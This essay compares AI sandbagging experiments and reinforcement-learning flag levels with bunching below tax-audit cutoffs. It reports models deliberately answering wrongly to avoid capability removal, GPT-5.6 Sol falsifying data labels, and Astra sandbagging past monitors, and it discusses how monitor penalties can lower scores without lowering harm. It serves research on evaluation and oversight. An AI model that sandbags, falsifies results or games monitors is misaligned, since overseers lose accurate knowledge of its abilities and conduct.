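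The test resembles an audit rule triggered by a reported figure, because developers can't see directly what a model knows and have to rely on its score. The model is told of a 50% limit, and removing its knowledge takes the place of the audit. Removal happens only when the score is above the limit, and then always, so the audit gap is 100 percentage points, compared with at most 17 at the US cutoff for company assets. A model that answers wrongly on purpose to stay below the limit is sandbagging.

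A tax audit mostly hurts people who have misreported, whereas in this test a model loses by answering honestly. A low score is therefore not evidence that the model was hiding anything before it read the rule.

### The first results

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published the first results in December 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus did worse on multiplication questions after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of their mathematical knowledge. They did so even when the researchers gave them no goal. The chain of thought, the reasoning written before the answers, described avoiding the removal so that the model could be deployed in its most helpful form.

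The arithmetic result could have been a fluke, so Apollo repeated the test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model underperformed in all five.

The model did not consistently lower its score when the researchers stopped it from reasoning in writing. They suspected that it could not work out a strategy and multiply three-digit numbers at the same time. When they switched to one-digit sums and very easy factual questions, the model did lower its score without written reasoning, but only slightly. Stopping just below a limit should be harder still, because the model also has to keep track of how many answers it has got right.

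In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), another team ran a similar test on Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. In the comparison condition, the rule was reversed, so a score below 95% in arithmetic would lead to more training and no release. The researchers also added random noise to the model while it had a reason to score low. On a subset of 30 school mathematics problems, fairly small amounts of noise brought its score back close to the maximum. Noise can't supply knowledge that a model lacks, so inability did not cause the low scores.

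### Avoiding a penalty or following an instruction

The model may have scored low because it interpreted the rule as a request from the researchers to stay below 50%. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with the search for language in apes, describes the limit as a "secondary instruction" given alongside the model's main goal.

Apollo tested this explanation in its follow-up by changing what the model read about the consequences of a high score.

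| Stated consequence of a high score | Did Claude 3.5 Sonnet underperform? |
|---|---|
| The model loses its knowledge of the subject | Yes |
| The model loses the knowledge and becomes more helpful to users | Yes |
| The developers release a more helpful model | Yes |
| The developers are very sad | No |

If the model had been trying to please its developers, it should have lowered its score most readily in the last case, but it didn't. Apollo concluded that the model behaved as if it aimed to be deployed with its abilities intact, since it underperformed even when losing them would have made it more helpful.

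The result is strong evidence against the idea that the model was trying to please its developers, but weaker evidence that it has a stable aim. Language models learn from human writing, including stories about machines that resist being altered, and a model continuing such a story would give the same four answers. In either case, a developer who relied on the score would underestimate the model's ability.

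Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes how GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, sandbagged to keep its capabilities because they served a long-term goal. Goals that the researchers wrote into its instructions significantly affected how often it behaved deceptively, so a rate from a test with a strongly worded goal can't be compared with a rate from a test without one.

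### From o3 to the models of 2026

In the same evaluation, GPT-5 behaved deceptively less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI also reported that training against covert behaviour had reduced sandbagging. But o3's ordinary training had increased it.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) compares o3 near the end of the training that built up its abilities, before any safety training, with the released version. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, rather than about the task. In a score-limit test without a stated goal, the share of samples with sandbagging rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and the share with metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

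In another test, where o3 could falsify a log of measurements, the same later training cut the rate of misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Sandbagging was one of the rare cases that got worse, and it persisted when the researchers varied the test in many ways. They attribute it at least partly to the stated consequences, which were limits on the model's release or abilities.

Two OpenAI models from 2026 did not respond to the incentive. The figures come from system cards, the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models.

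| Model | Result when a high score carried a penalty |
|---|---|
| o3 before safety training | Sandbagging in 1.7% of samples |
| o3 as released | Sandbagging in 10.8% of samples |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.6% of answers correct, despite a limit of 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No drop in accuracy |

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 describes three such tests by Apollo. In two of them, the model answered every question correctly whether or not it had a reason to fail. In the third, which had the 50% limit, it got about one answer in 250 wrong. Apollo called GPT-5.5 the first OpenAI model it had evaluated that did not sandbag on any of these tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports only that the model's accuracy on one of Apollo's tests did not fall when it had an incentive to answer wrongly.

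Even the highest rate in the table is low. If o3 would otherwise have answered everything correctly, and every sandbagged sample scored zero, its average would have fallen only to about 89%. A developer who ran the test several times would have seen that the model could score well above 50%. By comparison, about a third of the Spanish companies that were expected to be just above €6 million had moved out of that range.

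A low rate is less reassuring if a developer runs an important test only once, or if the rate depends on conditions that the researchers didn't try. o3's rate also rose during later training, so a low rate at one stage may not last. OpenAI says it is studying such behaviour now because models still write down much of this reasoning, and later models may not.

### Just under 50% or far below it

A tax economist would look at a histogram of the scores. Many scores between 45% and 50% would mean the models were bunching like the Spanish companies, while most scores near 10% would mean they were avoiding the penalty without aiming for the limit. The published results for o3, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol give shares of samples or average accuracy, not the distribution of scores.

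An average can't replace the scores of individual runs, because it doesn't show whether they cluster just below the limit. Ten runs that all score 45% have the same average as five runs at 90% and five at zero, but only the first set clusters just below a limit of 50%.

As with any flag level, a model has a reason to stay close to the limit only if it loses something by scoring lower. It could lose something if its training had made it reluctant to give wrong answers, or if a very low score would look suspicious. Random guessing on questions with four options gives 25%. A model that scores well below that must know many of the right answers to avoid them, so its score could reveal that it is choosing wrong answers on purpose.

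A model that does aim for the limit may still need a margin. If it sees all the questions together, it can plan to answer exactly half of them correctly. If it answers each one separately and can't keep count, it can only decide how often to be right. To have a 95% chance of getting no more than half right, it would have to aim for about 30% on a 10-question test and about 42% on a 100-question test. Its scores would then spread out below the limit, like the reports of taxpayers who know a secret cutoff only roughly.

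Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2025) that people can make language models hit a chosen score. Small models seem much less precise when someone merely tells them to do badly. In a pilot described in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), they did not score significantly below chance. One of them, Llama-3-8B, chose the fifth or sixth option in 58% of its answers, apparently largely regardless of the question. A model that answers this way scores near chance, whatever the limit is.

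Bunching is easier to measure here than in tax records because researchers can run the same model hundreds of times without a limit and use those scores as the counterfactual distribution, instead of fitting a curve. They could also move the limit from 50% to 60% and see whether the scores shift too. The control in OpenAI's study of o3 reversed the rule, so that scoring below the same limit would block the model's release. This is a good check that the direction of the incentive matters, but the reversed rule rewards high scores, so it can't show what the model would do with no rule.

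The questions would also have to be harder. GPT-5.5 could answer almost all of them, so to get under the limit it would have had to deliberately get nearly half of those wrong. That is like a company cutting its turnover from €12 million to €6 million, but the companies that bunched in Spain were mostly within 9% of the cutoff. A comparable test would use questions on which the model normally scores between 50% and 60%, so that a few wrong answers would bring it under the limit.

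Sandbagging could be easier to detect from a series of test scores than from a single one. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) models an AI agent that takes one test after another until a fixed number of rounds has passed or a measure of danger reaches a safety threshold. The paper uses the sequence of scores to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence. In principle, a sandbagging agent should adjust its scores according to how close it is to the threshold, which an incompetent agent has no reason to do.

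### Models that recognise the test

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote documents containing the rule and placed them where the model would read them. Critics can fairly call this contrived, because a real developer who planned to remove a model's knowledge would have little reason to tell the model just before the test. Apollo's five subjects and OpenAI's many variations show that the behaviour doesn't depend on one wording, but every version gives the model a rule and a reason to fail.

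An artificial test setup can also hide sandbagging. When GPT-5.5 faced the 50% limit, its reasoning showed at least moderate awareness of an alignment test in 52% of samples, and in some of them it identified the test as one for sandbagging or deception. The share was zero in the version without a reason to fail, so the rule itself evidently triggered this awareness. Similarly, o3's awareness of being tested grew during training only in the version that penalised high scores. GPT-5.5's 99.6% may therefore show how it behaves when it recognises a possible test, and it might answer differently if it treated the penalty as real.

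Results for GPT-5.6 Sol complicate this explanation. When the model appeared to recognise a test, it often misunderstood the purpose, and it was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples from one of Apollo's sandbagging tests. A model that misunderstands a test can't be passing it by working out the desired answer. However, Apollo measured these misunderstandings on a different test from the one in which Sol's accuracy did not drop.

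Rates of test awareness are also hard to compare between reports. OpenAI's three system cards from 2026 give rates for GPT-5.5 of 22.1%, 43% and 27.7% across Apollo's tests. The cards cover different sets of tests, and the version of the model and the length of time it could reason sometimes differ too.

A good result on a score-limit test is also weak evidence about other kinds of false reporting. In a simulated research task described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, although its accuracy had not dropped in the sandbagging test. GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. But Astra's output expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence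 about Astra's alignment in either direction.

OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to sandbag, seemed able to do so without alerting monitors designed to catch it. This does not show that Astra tends to sandbag without being told to, but it means that researchers can rely less on a model's written reasoning to judge whether a low score is deliberate.

### Limits that OpenAI publishes

The limits in OpenAI's own safety tests are closer to a real audit cutoff. OpenAI publishes "indicative thresholds" for its tests of dangerous biological skills, which are scores that count as evidence that a model needs stricter safeguards. The table compares the thresholds in the GPT-5.6 card with the best scores reported for the new models.

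| Test | Threshold | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 43.5% |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 80% | 84.1% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.0% |
| Predicting how well viral shells package | 0.600 | 0.529 |
| Predicting which proteins bind | 30% | 7.6% |
| Designing DNA sequences | 90% | 13.7% |

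The scores do not cluster just below the thresholds. Three are above them, and OpenAI applied the stricter safeguards associated with the first four tests. The score on the safe side closest to its threshold, 0.529, is almost the same as GPT-5.5's 0.528.

Seven scores are far too few to rule out bunching, and OpenAI doesn't describe telling the models about these thresholds before the tests. A model could have learned of similar thresholds from earlier system cards in its training data, but it would also have to recognise which test it was taking. The thresholds are useful mainly for future comparisons. If OpenAI raised a threshold and later models' scores rose to just below the new figure, that would be reason to suspect sandbagging, although models also improve for other reasons.

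## Training a model against a fixed flag level

In the score-limit tests, the model read about a limit and could respond to it. In reinforcement learning, where a grader rewards or penalises each output, training can bring a model's scores to just below a flag level even if the model has no information about the level and no intention of staying under it. The penalty stops pushing scores down once they are under the level, and any part of the reward that favours higher scores then keeps them close to it.

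### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a monitor scores outputs from 0 to 1, and the reward rises one for one with the score. This could happen if users prefer blunt answers and the monitor tends to rate blunt answers as more harmful. Any output above 0.8 loses 10. The model's scores vary randomly around an average $m$, in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the average reward is

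$$m-10\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{0.8-m}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The table shows the average score that earns the most, including for other sizes of penalty.

| Penalty above 0.8 | Standard deviation | Best average score | Outputs flagged, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 21 |
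| 100 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.1 |

The size of the penalty matters little. Raising it from 1 to 100 lowers the best average by only 0.08, while cutting the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.01 raises that average by 0.11. The smaller standard deviation also increases the average reward from 0.64 to 0.76, so training favours outputs with more predictable scores. The cluster could therefore tighten and move closer to the flag level as training continues.

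If the penalty is 2 per unit of score, each unit earns 1 and loses 2, so the best score is zero and no cluster forms.

Now suppose the reward depends on the score only through the penalty of 10 above 0.8. Training lowers the average score until flags become too rare to affect training. At an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the monitor flags about one output in 30,000, so a run of 10,000 outputs would probably contain no flag. Scores may end up near the flag level because training stopped moving them, but nothing in the reward keeps them there.

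The model's starting point also affects which way training moves it. If the reward again rises with the score and the model starts at an average of 0.96, only about one output in 1,500 avoids the penalty. Almost all outputs incur the same penalty of 10, so the differences in reward between them mostly favor higher scores. Training therefore pushes the model further above the flag level, whereas a firm at twice the audit cutoff knows it has to go lower to avoid an audit.

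### What theory predicts

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the learner a limit as well as a reward. A simulated robot might have to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost, such as the number of collisions, at or below $d$. One common method maximises

$$J_R-\lambda\,(J_C-d),$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward, $J_C$ the average cost and $\lambda$ a price that the method adjusts during training. The price rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, but never below zero. It can settle only if the average cost equals the limit or the price has reached zero. In theory, then, a learner meets exactly any limit that costs it reward.

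An average cost at the limit does not mean that individual attempts cluster there. Suppose a cautious attempt earns 100 at no cost, a reckless one earns 200 at a cost of 100, and the limit is 25. A robot that acts recklessly in a quarter of its attempts earns 125 on average at an average cost of exactly 25, but each attempt costs either 0 or 100. A flag level, by contrast, applies to each output separately, as an audit cutoff applies to each tax return.

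Strategic classification, a field of computer science, comes closer to the tax models. It studies decision rules whose outcomes people can influence by changing the information the rules use. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) credits Hardt and co-authors with the first study of the problem, in 2016. In a simple version in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), people pass if their test score reaches a threshold, and raising the score is harder the further they move it. Anyone who finds it worthwhile to raise their score chooses the passing score that is easiest to reach, which is the threshold itself.

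A decision-maker should never set the threshold below the standard it wants, and may do better to set it higher. Suppose a school wants to admit everyone who would score at least 60 without special preparation, and applicants are willing to work to gain up to 5 points. If the pass mark is 65, those who would have scored between 60 and 65 prepare enough to reach 65, and those below 60 give up. Scores cluster at 65, but the school admits the people it wanted. A developer could likewise set the flag level below the score at which behavior becomes harmful, so that a cluster just under the flag level would be harmless. This works only if a lower score means less actual harm.

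*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that. In its model, people can either improve, which takes more effort but always works, or manipulate their figures, which takes less effort but may fail. Those closest to the threshold choose manipulation. If the same holds for outputs, changes that affect only the score are most likely among outputs just above the flag level.

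### Cost limits for simulated robots

Limits on a robot's costs are convenient for studying clustering because the simulator counts the costs exactly. The early benchmark results in *OmniSafe* (2023) used a target average cost of 25. Four standard methods that ignored this target had average costs of roughly 450 to 960 in four tasks where a robot had to move without exceeding a speed limit. Meeting the target required cutting those costs by at least 94%, a far larger change than any tax cutoff in the earlier sections required.

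Some methods in the same results had an average cost of exactly 25.00 because they stop an attempt as soon as the violations exceed the permitted range. This apparently perfect bunching therefore does not show where a learner would settle by itself.

Benchmarks of this kind mostly measure whether a method stayed within the limit. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) divides each method's cost by the limit and marks the result as a breach or as compliance. *CRAX* (2026) gives the win to the method with the highest reward among those with a cost below 25. PPOLag was the only baseline method to satisfy every cost limit on CRAX's second and third levels, so exact compliance is evidently much harder than the theory suggests.

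The scoring in CRAX also creates a cutoff for researchers. A method with a cost above 25 can't win, so researchers have a reason to tune their methods until the cost falls just below that. A cluster of published costs just under 25 could come from this tuning as well as from what the robots learned.

Varying the limit would be more informative. *SGPC* (2026) trains robots on tasks from Safety-Gymnasium at limits of 25, 15 and 5, and its tables report means and standard deviations. If costs fall as the limit is lowered, the limit is clearly constraining them. But as the example of the cautious and reckless robot shows, only the costs of individual attempts can show whether they cluster just below the limit.

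### Length limits for reasoning models

Length limits provide better evidence because they apply to each response of a language model. Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and every token (a word or part of a word) takes computing time, so developers often penalise responses that exceed a set length.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, used a rule very similar to the one in the illustration. A response to a mathematics problem earned a reward only if it was correct and no longer than 4,000 tokens. They applied the rule to two small versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They then trained each model further with a limit of 2,000 tokens on problems it already solved at least half the time. The table gives the larger model's average response length, in tokens, on five sets of test problems.

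| Test problems | Before training | Limit of 4,000 | Limit of 2,000 on easier problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-24 | 13,241 | 3,230 | 2,878 |
| Olympiad | 8,837 | 2,592 | 2,296 |
| AMC | 7,461 | 2,512 | 2,286 |
| Minerva | 5,199 | 2,058 | 1,896 |
| MATH | 3,999 | 1,634 | 1,481 |

On AIME-24, a difficult competition, the average ended fairly close to the limit, and the smaller model's average was closer still, at 3,551. On the easier MATH problems, the average was already about 4,000 before training and fell far below that. The model seems to have learned to reason more briefly in general, rather than learning a separate length for each problem. It also answered slightly more MATH problems correctly after training, so the longer responses had not been improving its accuracy.

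The change in response length during training is consistent with the idea that reward pulls responses towards the limit. Average length first dropped quickly and then rose gradually, which Liu and colleagues interpret as the model learning to use the whole permitted length. This pattern appeared only when they discarded problems on which all 16 of the model's attempts earned a reward or none did. Without this filter, average length stayed at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. They attribute this to easy problems, which dominated that run and trained the model to be brief.

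The filter also helps when a model starts above the level. At the beginning of training, all 16 attempts earned no reward on nearly half of the problems, mostly because every response was too long, so the model couldn't learn from those problems how to change.

When Liu and colleagues halved the limit for easier problems, the larger model's average length on MATH fell by only 9%. If its responses had been just under 4,000 tokens, the new limit should have shortened them much more. A different model, trained with a limit of 6,000 tokens, averaged 3,867 on AIME-24, or 64% of its limit, compared with 81% and 89% for the two DeepSeek models. The limit clearly shortens responses, but average length is not closely tied to it.

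As with test scores, these averages don't show whether individual responses cluster. The models could write up to 32,000 tokens in these tests, so a few long responses could have raised the average considerably. Multiplying the paper's average number of reasoning steps by their average length gives about 3,100 tokens for the larger model's correct responses on AIME-24 and 3,900 for its incorrect ones. Incorrect responses receive no reward at any length, so keeping them under the limit doesn't increase the reward.

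#### Gradual penalties and stated limits

*DAPO* (2025) replaced the sudden penalty with one that grows with length. *FLOORA* (2026), which adapts the method to a model for designing floor plans, writes the penalty as

$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0, & \ell\le L-W\\[2pt] \dfrac{(L-W)-\ell}{W}, & L-W<\ell\le L\\[4pt] -1, & \ell>L\end{cases}$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the response, $L$ the maximum and $W$ the width of the range over which the penalty grows. *FLOORA* notes that this gives no incentive for shorter responses, since everything below $L-W$ is free.

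A gradual penalty should move a cluster but not necessarily prevent one. If the maximum is 5,000 tokens and the penalty starts at 4,000, each 100 tokens beyond 4,000 lowers the reward by 0.1. According to *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), DAPO gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so another 100 tokens are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by at least 5 percentage points. Few 100-token additions would do that, so a model that benefits from longer reasoning should tend to stop at around 4,000 tokens.

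Researchers disagree about how much models benefit from longer reasoning. *DARTS* (2026) reports that a larger length penalty reduced performance by 2–7%, while Liu and colleagues cut length by around 70% without losing accuracy and attribute earlier losses to poor training methods. Both can probably be right, since hard problems need more reasoning than easy ones. If so, clustering at a length limit should appear mainly on hard problems.

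A penalty on every token keeps shortening responses well below any such limit. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) tested one on a small model multiplying a string of numbers. After long initial training, the model had learned to give correct answers of medium length, and the penalty made it accurate and quick. Under the same penalty, a model with less initial training failed to learn. A fixed limit leaves more room for learning, but it provides no incentive to shorten responses more than the limit requires.

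Some developers disclose the cutoff by stating the length limit in the prompt. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model to keep to the length a user asks for. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a Korean model trained in two stages, with limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. The reward favoured matching the stated length exactly for about 300 steps, and then a different reward, meant to shorten the reasoning wherever possible, was used for about 100 more. A cluster at the stated length would be expected after the first stage, because the model earned reward for matching that length. A cluster after the second stage could be left over from the first.

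### Checks that developers keep out of training

Unlike a token count, which measures the length of a response exactly, a monitor can be wrong about harm, so penalising what it flags can remove the flag and leave the behaviour. Developers can protect some of their evidence, especially the model's chain of thought, by keeping it away from the grader. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from across the field, warned that the chain of thought may be a fragile source of evidence and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

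In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines advise developers not to let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Prevent training on chain-of-thought" among the guidelines' headings.

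OpenAI still wants some checks in training. The Indian Express reports that graders should still penalise models that try to exploit their test environments. The reward can therefore include a flag level for actions, while the model's reasoning remains available as separate evidence of what it is doing. Similarly, random audits can find evasion in tax returns that the usual rules would pass.

Keeping the two apart has proved difficult. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, despite a policy against it. The company found no clear drop in how well monitors could use the reasoning but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review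 of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

Anthropic made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites the company's report that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A developer that wants to use a check as independent evidence therefore has to verify that the check stayed out of training.

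A check can also lose its independence without being part of the reward. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines tell developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested and to set levels that block further progress. If a team adjusts its training and measures again until the figure is low enough, finished models could cluster just below the blocking level even though no model was rewarded for being there. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company evaluates how well it can monitor a model both during training and before release, and that it requires a safety review before each new stage. Repeated measurements help find problems early, but a developer would learn more from the final result if it held back at least one measurement until the end.

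### Where the comparison with taxpayers fails

A firm and a model in training can have the same incentive to stop just short of a level. A Spanish company can read that the limit is €6.01 million, but a model in training learns where a flag level is only because some of its outputs cross it. Research on strategic classification includes a similar case, in which people have to infer a hidden rule from its past decisions. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) describes the "price of opacity", the accuracy a decision-maker loses when people have to estimate the rule instead of being told it.

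The model also can't adjust when the flag level changes. A company that hears of a new audit cutoff can change its next return, but a model keeps producing the scores it learned until someone retrains it. A developer who secretly tightened the flag level after training would therefore catch many outputs that score just below the old one. The same tactic would work for a tax office for perhaps a year before companies adjusted.

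A monitor's score is also much less reliable than a turnover figure. Suppose that half of the variation in the score across a model's possible outputs reflects harm and half reflects wording unrelated to harm. If training lowers the average score by 0.2 simply by selecting lower-scoring outputs, harm falls by only about 0.1 on the same scale. This happens even if the model learns no tricks, because selecting for low scores also selects outputs that the monitor underrates.

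This difference can also help the developer, because training can remove the penalised behaviour entirely, whereas a firm that stays under a size limit is still in business. For many harmful requests, a model usually either gives the dangerous instructions or refuses. If the refusal scores 0.05 and the instructions 0.9, a penalty above 0.8 makes refusal more likely and produces no scores just below 0.8. The shorter responses on MATH are a milder example, in which a limit changed behaviour well beyond the responses that broke it.

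### How to test for clustering at a flag level

The experiments on cost and length can't show whether training makes a monitor's scores cluster just below its flag level, because a simulator or a counter measures the limited quantity exactly. A direct test would plot the monitor's scores around that level before and after training. Researchers would also need a copy of the model trained with the same reward but no penalty, because training for quality alone can raise or lower the scores. That copy would show how the scores would be distributed without the penalty.

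Anyone looking for clustering should check more than the scores just below the flag level. In the illustration with a standard deviation of 0.05, 85% of outputs score between 0.60 and 0.80, but only 2% score between 0.75 and 0.80. Comparing only that last band would therefore miss almost the whole cluster.

Training more copies with a different flag level would show whether the flag level determines where the scores settle. If the level in the illustration moved from 0.8 to 0.6, the best average would fall from 0.65 to 0.45. If training had removed the behaviour, scores would be close to zero at both levels. Each level would need several training runs, because even thousands of outputs from one run show only what one model happened to learn.

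The researchers would then assess the same outputs with a check that was not used in training. The table shows how they could interpret the results.

| Scores from the monitor used in training | Harm according to the separate check | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the flag level | Somewhat lower | The model became less harmful, but only as far as the penalty required |
| Just below the flag level | Unchanged | Only the score changed |
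| Near zero | Near zero | Training removed the behaviour |
| Near zero | Unchanged | The monitor no longer measures harm in this model |

Another monitor built on a similar language model may make the same mistakes as the first, so people should rate at least a sample of the outputs without knowing which copy produced each one.

The method would be easy to test on response length. Liu and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could collect several thousand responses to hard problems and plot the distribution of their lengths near 4,000 tokens. The original DeepSeek models would be a first comparison, although copies trained without the limit would be a better one.
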